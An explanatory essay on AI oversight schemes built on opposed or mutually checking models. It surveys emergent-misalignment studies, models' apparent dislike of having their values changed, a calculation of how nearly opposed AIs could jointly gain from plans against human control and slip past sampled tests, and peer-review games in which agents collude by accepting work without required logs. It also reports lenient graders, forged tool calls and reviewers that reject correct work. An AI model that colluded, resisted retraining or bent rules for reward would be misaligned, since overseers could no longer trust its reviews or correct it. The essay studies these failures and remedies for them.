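Reversing the goal works for software that searches for whatever scores highest on an explicit formula. A company that used machine learning to design drugs once had its software seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, the software had found one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many molecules it predicted to be deadlier. The scoring rule was separate from the rest of the software, so the developers could simply change it. A language model has no separate formula for its goals, so its developers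 have to retrain it and see what it learns.

### A sign error in 2019

OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a language model on a negated reward, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports. They were training a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books cheerfully. People picked the most positive continuation from each set of four. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 learned to write text that scored well. A penalty for straying from the original model's way of writing kept the text natural.

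During a reorganisation of the code, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying from the original model's writing. The full reward was *r* − β*D*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *D* measures how far the writing has strayed, and β sets the size of the penalty. Negating all of it gives −*r* + β*D*, which rewards unnatural writing. The account makes sense if the second flip restored the penalty, leaving −*r* − β*D*. The model was then trained to produce fluent text that the raters would hate.

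The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

The opposite of a cheerful storyteller is presumably a gloomy one. But raters had instructions to treat explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its attitude was positive. They could still choose a sad continuation if the other three were worse, so the reward model probably learned to score explicit text much lower than sad text.

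Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of such training. It multiplies each continuation's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Reversed training uses *e*^(−*r*/β) instead. The table applies both formulas to invented rewards and probabilities, with β set to 0.4.

| Continuation | Reward | Original model | Intended training | Reversed training |
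|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 | 20% | 79.8% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 0 | 59.9% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Sad | −1 | 20% | 0.5% | 9.7% |
| Explicit | −4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 87.8% |

Explicit text is 1/200 as common as sad text before the reversed training and nine times as common afterward. This lowest-scoring kind of text comes to dominate even though it has little to do with the quality the researchers wanted to reward.

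This happened to a small, long-obsolete model that wrote only a sentence or so at a time. It shows that training on a negated reward can produce fluent text with very low scores, but not that the model wanted anything. Explicit text alone also can't show whether a model would rank a sad story above a happy one, as a true opposite would.

### Why the opposite reward leaves the goal open

Even a reward with the correct sign can fit several goals. In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to fit the training reward. For example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

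Suppose somebody trains a second agent on the negated reward, so that it loses a point for touching the coin. It can get a perfect score by walking left, standing still or jumping into the first pit, and the reward doesn't favour any of these over the others. An agent that learned to stand still would not have learned to avoid coins. If the coin then appeared somewhere else, the two agents might not conflict over it, because the first agent hadn't learned to seek coins either.

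In a more recent experiment, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding each copy for inaccurate answers in one area (health, law, car maintenance or computer code). As training went on, the models also began to give malicious or illegal advice on unrelated questions. The effect was strongest in a version of o3-mini that had never had safety training. In their written reasoning, some models adopted characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

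A model with only its goal of giving good car advice reversed would give bad car advice and otherwise behave normally. Wang and colleagues note that a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a set of example answers. They suggest that general misbehaviour was therefore easy to specify, perhaps because the model already had some representation of it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

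Betley and colleagues had discovered this spread earlier in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

The rates depend heavily on the training data and the test questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models misbehaved much more often and their answers were almost always coherent, whereas a third of the answers from a Qwen model trained on insecure code were incoherent. The table compares these results with those of *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment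 Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), which used harmless training data. The rates are only roughly comparable because the studies used different models.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4o, selected questions | 20% |
| Insecure code, GPT-4o, questions fixed in advance | 5.7% |
| Insecure code, Qwen Coder 32B | 6% |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice, Qwen 32B | 18–39% |
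| Harmless aesthetic preferences | 5.9% |
| Scatological preferences | 4.5% |

A reader of Turner and colleagues' post, who supplied the two GPT-4o figures, thought the effect was narrower than its name suggests. On the questions fixed in advance, a GPT-4o trained only to comply with harmful requests scored 5.2 per cent, almost the same as the insecure-code model. The reader also argued that bad medical advice is a small step from bad relationship advice. The researchers replied that a model trained on bad medical advice had recommended pyramid schemes and murder, which they considered a large step. The harmless datasets are another reason for caution, because a model can apparently reach a rate of about 5 per cent without malicious training data.

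Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they associate with toxic characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

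The training therefore seems to strengthen a kind of character the model had already learned from its pretraining text, which is very different from negating a helpful assistant's goals. The villain and the hero of a story disagree about a great deal, but both usually want to stay alive. Two models that had learned these roles might share that goal too.

### How inconsistent the misaligned models are

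If narrow training had given these models a new goal, their behavior should match how they describe themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning one Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

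Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although the security and legal models were among the most harmful of the six. The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent when it was harmful.

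*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found a closer match between how models behaved and how they described themselves, mostly in models trained on false trivia. Models trained on code again showed weaker and less consistent changes. Asking a model whether it is hostile is therefore an unreliable test.

The misbehaviour also varies from one attempt to the next. All six models gave harmful answers to many more questions when Weckauff and colleagues counted the worst of ten attempts instead of a single attempt. The insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65 per cent of questions. A model that answered every question harmfully one time in ten would produce the same figure, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65.

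Results also vary between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100 and report averages between 73 and 99, depending on the question. On their two larger sets of questions, these scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, before it was trained as an assistant. Some of the variation therefore seems to come from pretraining and persist through fine-tuning.

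### Antagonism as a trained trait

These results suggest that if developers train a reviewer to be hostile to one model, the hostility may spread to other targets, including the people the reviewer is supposed to protect. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. This makes it harder to limit the hostility to one opponent, though nobody in these experiments tried. The attackers in self-play also had a well-defined role and were not trained to give users bad answers in ordinary use.

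*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes another way for the trait to spread. Fine-tuning the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned version made it misaligned too, at slightly higher rates than that version. Developers who used a hostile reviewer's reports as training data might pass on its hostility along with its criticisms.

The trait may also disappear when developers need it. Wang and colleagues removed the effects of insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples. Developers regularly update their models, so an unrelated update could remove a reviewer's hostility without anybody noticing. It is less clear how quickly this would happen. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed enough for a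 large improvement, and the model then seemed to resist learning to misbehave again. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

Rao and colleagues also found that training on the bad advice hardly changed how models responded to openly harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but the training hadn't reversed their behaviour in general.

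It is also uncertain how often ordinary reinforcement learning leads to broad misbehaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more generally. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, looked for the same effect outside the company. A reader of their post observed that the rates of misalignment were low on every test but one, and that the margins of error were fairly wide.

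For oversight, the inconsistency may matter more than the average rate. A reviewer that is hostile in a fifth of its answers may behave much like the original model in the rest, and overseers can't tell in advance which kind they will get.

### Measuring what models prefer

Developers would have a better chance of reversing a model's utility function if they could measure it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the utility functions of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model to choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't count as a preference for an outcome.

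Language models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For example, if both variances are 0.5 and the means differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated the means and variances from some of the answers and checked how well they predicted the others.

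Larger models' answers fitted such a utility function better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility requires.

The main criticism of this method is that a forced choice may create a preference where none exists. A model with no view about parrots and property rights still has to answer "A" or "B", and a consistent rule for choosing between descriptions could look like a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models picked the option with their highest measured utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is more than chance when there are several options,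 but the measured utilities leave many choices unexplained. The open questions also tested only what the models said, and Weckauff and colleagues' results show that what a model says about itself can differ greatly from what it does.

The measured utilities of different models became more similar as the models became more capable, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If the measurements do capture preferences, choosing models from rival companies would not supply opposed goals, just as it didn't supply independent errors.

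The larger models also disliked the idea of a reversal. When the researchers included outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would flip in the future, larger models rated a flip lower the more strongly they held the preference. The researchers caution that this doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes. But if two models both dislike having their values changed, they share an interest in preventing retraining.

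Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's measured utilities by training it towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Developers can therefore shift a model's stated preferences to some extent, and they could use the same approach to train a model to reverse its choice between every pair of outcomes. But the model might learn only to give the opposite answer to questions of this form, and still act on its old preferences in real tasks.

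### Errors leave something to share

Suppose the developers do much better than this and get two models whose goals are nearly opposite. They intend one to have the utility function *u* and the other −*u*, but training is imperfect. The first learns *u* + *e*₁ and the second learns −*u* + *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are errors that vary between outcomes. Adding the two gives

(*u* + *e*₁) + (−*u* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ + *e*₂.

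When the two models' utilities are added, the intended goals cancel out and only the errors, *e*₁ + *e*₂, remain. The game is zero-sum only if this sum is the same for every outcome. If the sum is higher for some plan than for continued human control, the two models jointly gain from that plan.

Unrelated errors would be enough for this, but models that start from the same pretrained network will probably have related ones. Let *s* be a disposition that both inherit, such as a preference for staying in use, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the remaining errors. Then *e*₁ = *s* + *n*₁ and *e*₂ = *s* + *n*₂, so their sum is 2*s* + *n*₁ + *n*₂. Training that reverses *u* may leave *s* unchanged, in which case the two copies of *s* add instead of cancelling.

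How much the models could gain depends on how many plans they can consider. Suppose each model's utilities over possible outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the correlation between the two models' utilities be −0.95, where −1 would mean exact opposition. The variance of the sum is

1 + 1 + 2 × (−0.95) = 0.1,

so its standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.32. The best of a million independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million outcomes therefore offers the two models a joint gain of about 4.9 × 0.32, or 1.5 units, compared with an average outcome. The next table shows how this changes with the correlation and the number of outcomes.

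| Outcomes searched | Correlation −0.95 | Correlation −0.99 | Correlation −0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| A million | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| A billion | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

A stronger planner can search more outcomes and find a larger gain, but the gain grows slowly. At a correlation of −0.95, a thousandfold larger search adds only about 0.4 or 0.5 units. Better training helps more than limiting the search, but to cut the gain to a tenth, the developers would have to improve the correlation from −0.95 to −0.9995.

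A joint gain doesn't always benefit both models. The outcome with the highest total might give one model 3 units and leave the other 1.5 units worse off, in which case the second would refuse unless the first could compensate it. If compensation isn't possible, the models can look for the outcome that is best for whichever of them does worse. With a million outcomes and a correlation of −0.95, that outcome gives each about 0.6 units.

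These figures depend on the strong assumptions that human control is an average outcome for both models, the two utility scales are comparable, the outcomes are independent, and the normal distribution holds even for very unusual outcomes. The gain would be smaller if human control already served the models' common interests, and utilities with an upper limit would reduce the largest gains. The models must also be able to find the plan, carry it out and trust each other to keep to it, which is difficult for nearly opposed systems. But if the errors include a common preference for staying in use, the models don't need to search a million outcomes to find something they both want.

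### What sampled questions can miss

Developers could test a pair of models by asking both to compare each of a sample of outcomes with human control. At a correlation of −0.95, about 5 per cent of outcomes are better than average for both models. A test with 500 outcomes would contain about 25 of these, which should be enough to show that the models aren't exact opposites.

But most of these outcomes offer at least one of the models very little. Only about 1 in 37,000 would give each model half a unit or more. A test of 500 random outcomes has a 99 per cent chance of missing all of them, while a search through a million would find about 27. The test measures how opposed the models are on typical outcomes, but colluding models would look for the most unusual ones.

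Even a perfect test score can't rule out outcomes that both models prefer to human control. If developers test 3,000 random outcomes and find none of this kind, they can be 95 per cent confident that such outcomes make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, which could still be almost a thousand in a million. Testing more outcomes lowers this limit, but only testing every outcome would bring it to zero.

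This calculation also assumes that the models answer truthfully and consistently. The repeated tests of misaligned models showed that a single answer can miss behaviour that appears in one answer in ten. A model that recognises the test might also give answers that don't match how it would act.

Finally, the calculation covers only the set of outcomes the developers sample from. Two models could have perfectly opposed preferences over that whole set and still agree about something outside it. People have to write the test questions or describe what a program should generate, and they might not think to include a plan that two very capable systems could work out together.

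## Two agents that check each other's work

Overseers could also have two models check each other's work under the same rule, without trying to oppose their goals. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied such pairs in a game where collusion appeared. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, later trained agents to resist this collusion, and Cahyono tested ways of breaking it up once it had started.

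Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug, while the software logs every tool it uses. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Alice may accept only if she has received Bob's complete log, and Bob follows the same rule. But a log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule requires both to reject every time.

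Across ten models, the agents began accepting each other's work without the logs in 93.6 per cent of games. An episode counts as collusive when both agents do this. Luo and colleagues recalculated the rate of collusion using a fifth of the original task sequences. The share of collusive episodes ranged from 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the tasks, colluded in 82 per cent of episodes.

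### Why accepting pays

After each episode, both agents earn 10 points for every verdict that judges the work correctly, whether or not the reviewer had the log. When Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, the agents completed 87 per cent of their tasks correctly. Accepting without the log therefore earns 10 × 0.87 = 8.7 points on average, and rejecting earns 10 × 0.13 = 1.3.

Each agent also receives the points for the other's verdict. The table shows their average payoffs per episode, with Alice's first.

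| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice accepts** | 17.4, 17.4 | 10, 10 |
| **Alice rejects** | 10, 10 | 2.6, 2.6 |

The agents' payoffs are identical in every cell, so they have no conflict of interest. Unlike a system that exposes its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, Alice loses points if she rejects Bob's work, and Bob loses points too. The agents' only reason not to accept is their instructions, which ask them to maximise reward while complying with the rule.

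The agents don't start out colluding. They come to it through the feedback:

1. In the first episode, Alice rejects Bob's work because she doesn't have his log.
2. His work was probably correct, in which case she learns that her verdict was wrong. If she keeps rejecting, she has a 95 per cent chance of getting this feedback at least twice in three episodes.
3. She writes a private note about why she scored badly, which stays in her memory. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing".
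4. She accepts in a later episode and usually learns that she was right.
5. Bob has been getting the same feedback. Once he accepts too, both usually continue.

The agents' notes support this account. In the original records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8 per cent of the time after such a note, and 11.4 per cent after other notes. However, a language model classified the notes, and a note may record a decision without causing it. Cahyono ran 45 pairs for ten episodes without rewards or feedback and none colluded, which is stronger evidence that the reward matters.

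The incentive doesn't explain why some models collude more than others. Accepting earns more reward when the other agent is more reliable, but Gemma colluded much less than Gemini 3.7 Flash even though Gemma did slightly better on the tasks. Models evidently differ in how readily they break a rule for reward.

Collusion also let faulty work through. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, 13 per cent of the untrained agents' work was wrong, and their partners accepted about four fifths of the faulty work.

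### Breaking up a pair that already colludes

If reward causes collusion, one might expect removing the reward to end it. Cahyono tested this with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, using a version of the game with only two rounds of messages. For each model, he saved the histories of 15 pairs once both agents had accepted without logs for the second time. He then resumed them under different conditions, in 1,325 runs in total. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards, usually over five episodes.

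| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, explained | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
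| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Most pairs kept colluding after they learned that nobody would pay them any more. Cahyono also took histories from before the collusion, which were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. Nearly all the agents accepted immediately, so they weren't simply repeating their last verdict.

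The penalty applied to every acceptance without a log. If the work is again correct 87 per cent of the time, and only the agent that accepts pays the penalty, the payoffs become:

| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice accepts** | 7.4, 7.4 | 0, 10 |
| **Alice rejects** | 10, 0 | 2.6, 2.6 |

The penalty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent scores higher by rejecting, whatever the other does, but both still prefer mutual acceptance to mutual rejection. An agent that compares its current score with the low scores it remembers from the early episodes might have no reason to change. The penalty also lasted only four episodes, which gave the agents little time to discover that they could score higher by rejecting.

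A message explaining that the agent had broken the rule made the penalty much more effective for GPT-6-Luna, but had less effect on the other two models. Garra found that pricing agents responded more to lost profits than to a warning, so neither remedy is reliably stronger.

Replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended mutual acceptance when there was no reward, because the newcomer always followed the rule. But the remaining agent still accepted work without the log in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts for the three models. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to do the same. With GPT-6-Luna, pairs with one experienced colluder accepted each other's work twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. Using a different model as the newcomer gave little protection when both models faced the same incentive, and collusion returned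 in 69 of 90 such runs.

Wiping both agents' memories stopped the collusion in every case without a reward, but a partial wipe often didn't. Deleting the past chat stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding completely, but Gemini still colluded in 45 per cent of episodes and DeepSeek continued as before. Deleting the private notes had little effect on any of them, so the agents don't need the notes to keep colluding, though the notes seem to help collusion start.

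The most reliable remedy was to repair the channel so that complete logs could get through. Cahyono then made Bob's work faulty and counted how often Alice accepted it. Agents that had been colluding could still check work properly when they had the evidence. They accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini, almost the same as agents with no memory of colluding.

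These results come mostly from one kind of task and from pairs chosen because they had already colluded. In a small test on database searches, GPT-6-Luna colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after a notice that the reward had stopped, so whether collusion persists depends partly on the task.

### Conspiracy or an unworkable rule?

One could object that the agents have simply learned that the rule is unworkable. They can't send complete logs, the work is usually correct, and the feedback penalises them for following instructions. A sensible employee might also start accepting a good summary. Cahyono largely agrees that the behaviour starts as a reasonable adaptation, but thinks its persistence without a reward is harder to justify.

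Several of his tests support the objection. In one, an auditor asked each GPT-6-Luna agent whether it had received its partner's log, and an honest "no" would make the partner lose 10 points. The colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes, but none lied to the auditor. In another, Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it because he had accepted hers. She accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. When the agents could not exchange messages, they accepted only 4 times in 60. The agents seem to have decided that summaries were good enough, without forming a general alliance against the people in charge.

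Cahyono found explicit agreements between the paired agents in five of the Gemini histories and four of the DeepSeek ones, but in none for GPT-6-Luna. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", and explained that the complete logs wouldn't fit. Such an agreement goes further than two agents independently giving up on a rule, because each has the other's promise to accept. Overseers could find these agreements by reading the messages, but the other 36 histories contained none.

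The agreements may also make collusion harder to remove. After Cahyono deleted the past chat, the Gemini pairs that had made an agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, while the other pairs did so in 11 of 50. The agents may have repeated the terms elsewhere in their memories, such as in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. This is weak evidence because there were only five such histories. Both groups also kept colluding when the reward simply stopped.

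Despite the objection, this is still collusion in the broad sense, which requires no intent. *Colosseum* (2026) also leaves intent out, and compares how strongly the designers induce agents to favour a coalition with how strongly the agents favour it in practice. It calls collusion unprompted if the designers don't induce the agents to favour the coalition but the agents do so anyway.

The objection does affect how overseers should respond to collusion. If the agents had wanted to deceive people, they could have used a repaired channel to send each other more convincing lies. Instead they read the logs and rejected the faulty work. Designers can therefore prevent some collusion by making sure agents can follow their rules without being penalized for it in feedback. Better rules would do less to stop agents that share an interest in hiding faults.

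### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Another remedy is to keep rewarding correct verdicts but add a penalty for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Luo and colleagues show that the necessary penalty depends on how reliable the worker is. Suppose a reviewer without the log gets 1 for accepting correct work and −(1 + λ) for accepting faulty work, where λ is the extra penalty. It gets −1 for rejecting correct work and 1 for rejecting faulty work. If the work is correct with probability *p*:

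1. Accepting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average.
2. Rejecting is worth −*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 2*p*.
3. Accepting is better if 2*p* > (1 − *p*)(2 + λ), which is the same as λ < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The reviewer therefore has a reason to reject only if λ is larger than (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

| Worker's reliability | Penalty λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
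| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |
| 99.9% | 1,996 |

The penalty has to grow because the reviewer incurs it only when the worker makes a mistake. If the worker is 99 per cent reliable, the reviewer is penalised for one in a hundred acceptances and gains from the other ninety-nine. Training would then depend on rare, very large penalties. Developers would also need to know *p*, which changes as the agents improve.

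A penalty for every acceptance without a log doesn't have this problem. In the original scoring, accepting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) points more than rejecting. This never exceeds 10, however reliable the worker becomes, so a penalty above 10 always makes rejecting the better choice when there is no log. PROVE, a training method from Luo and colleagues, uses the same idea. A reviewer that has the complete log gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the complete log, it gets 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, whether or not the work was correct. A simple program checks the messages for the log, so the agents can't earn the reward by vouching for each other.

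The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original, misleading scores during the game, while the training algorithm used the new rewards to adjust their weights. The algorithm also rewarded each agent for doing its own task correctly. After four of the twelve training rounds, the version with this extra reward solved 86.7 per cent of tasks, and a version without it solved 80.8 per cent.

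On ten task sequences kept out of training, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. The agents did their own tasks about as well as before, and the improvement lasted for four episodes beyond the length of the training games. It also held when the rule was reworded and when the message limit was changed.

One trained agent was enough to prevent most collusion. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69 per cent. This fits Drexler's point that collusion is fragile when it needs everyone to take part. The trained agent refuses because of its training, even though both agents would score more by accepting.

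The agents still got feedback that their rejections were wrong, and they got it more than three times as often as before because they rejected more often. But they wrote fewer notes relaxing the rule, and after writing one, they accepted in the next episode only 9 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. In the one remaining collusive episode, an agent had decided to accept its partner's work "if she accepts mine, prioritizing reward maximization".

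The trained agents didn't become much better at finding faults. When messages were too short to include the logs, they rejected almost everything, including nearly all the faulty work. When there was room for the logs, the reported percentages imply that they accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work, compared with 18 of 26 before training. PROVE mainly teaches agents to wait for the required evidence, which they may still misjudge.

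A deployed version of PROVE would also need logs that the agents can't alter. Luo and colleagues note that in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, agents forged tool calls in their own transcripts.

Training can also directly make a grader approve too much. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines what happens when one model both writes answers and grades them, and training rewards high grades. The model can increase its reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently. Because the same weights do both, the training algorithm doesn't inherently favor better answers. Without safeguards, the grader may come to approve almost everything.

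### A reviewer paid to oppose the worker

Opposed payoffs would remove the incentive for mutual approval. Suppose a worker gets a payoff of 1 when a reviewer accepts its work and 0 otherwise, and the reviewer gets the negative of the worker's payoff. The reviewer gets -1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, so it will reject everything, including the 87 per cent of work that is correct.

If Alice and Bob each act as both worker and reviewer, their total payoffs are:

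| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice accepts** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice rejects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both agents reject. The game is zero-sum, so they can't both gain from an agreement to accept, even if they play repeatedly.

But the overseers learn nothing from a reviewer that rejects everything. After a rejection, the chance that the work is correct is still 87 per cent, as it was before the review. The worker also has no reason to do good work, since the reviewer will reject it anyway. An acceptance from a reviewer that accepts everything is just as uninformative.

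The overseers might instead reward the worker according to whether its work later proves correct, and give the reviewer the negative of the worker's reward. Then the reviewer's verdict no longer affects its reward, so it has no reason to be honest. For opposition to produce useful reviews, the reviewer's reward has to depend on whether its accusation is true, which requires a judge or evidence from outside the pair.

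Even without opposed payoffs, some models reject far too much. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review hardware designs written in code. Each model saw a correct and a faulty version of each of 114 designs, one version at a time. Together, they rejected correct versions 325 times and missed faults only 59 times. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8 per cent of faulty versions but rejected 58.8 per cent of correct ones. The models had no history of feedback that could teach them to be more lenient.

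If 87 per cent of the designs were correct, as in the peer-checking game, the chance that one rejected by GPT-4.1 had a fault would be

(0.13 × 0.982) / (0.13 × 0.982 + 0.87 × 0.588),

or about 20 per cent. That is only slightly more informative than rejecting everything, when the figure would be 13 per cent. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which rejected just 1.8 per cent of correct designs, it would be 89 per cent. Paying a reviewer only to oppose the worker would push it further towards GPT-4.1's kind of error.

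An agent may also correctly reject a design but give the wrong explanation. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 per cent of the faulty designs but identified the actual fault in only 41 per cent. Overseers who reward rejections without checking the explanations would give the same reward whether or not the explanation was right.

Telling a model to be critical can cause similar problems. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a critic had to challenge another model's review of some code. In one case, the critic agreed with the reviewer's tentative complaints and added a speculative one. In another, it raised a real fault and then withdrew its objection. With the original instructions, this method scored 0.457 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many real faults a review finds with how many of its complaints are real. The three alternatives scored about 0.50. Better instructions raised the score to 0.533,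 so a critic can be useful if its instructions limit how it performs the role.

### Opposition with evidence from outside the pair

A reviewer whose reward is opposed to the writer's can still be informative if a third party checks its accusations. In *RLAC* (2025), one model writes a text, such as a short biography, and a critic picks a claim in it that is probably wrong. A separate program checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets 1 and the writer gets 0, and if it is right, the scores are reversed.

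The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, but the critic has to find a real mistake to win, not just reject the biography. With an 8-billion-parameter model, 88.9 per cent of the facts in eight-sentence biographies were correct after this training, compared with 86.7 per cent for a method that checked every fact. The critic's choices reduced the number of checks from about 439,000 to 77,000. The method needs a program or source that can settle the critic's accusation, which overseers may not have for a long research plan.

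The judge in a debate serves the same purpose, but its limits affect what the critic can learn. Kenton and colleagues separately trained a critic using the correct answers to mathematics problems. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it directly for recognising whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore recognise a fault and still have trouble proving it to a weaker judge.

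Overseers can also penalise false accusations. Suppose a reviewer earns *c* for rejecting faulty work, loses *f* for rejecting correct work and gets 0 for accepting. If it assigns probability *q* to the work being correct, its expected reward for rejecting is (1 − *q*)*c* − *qf*, which is positive only if *q* is below *c*/(*c* + *f*). When 87 per cent of work is correct, a reviewer that rejects everything without reading it will lose on average once *f* exceeds about 0.15*c*, so it has to find out which work is faulty to earn anything.

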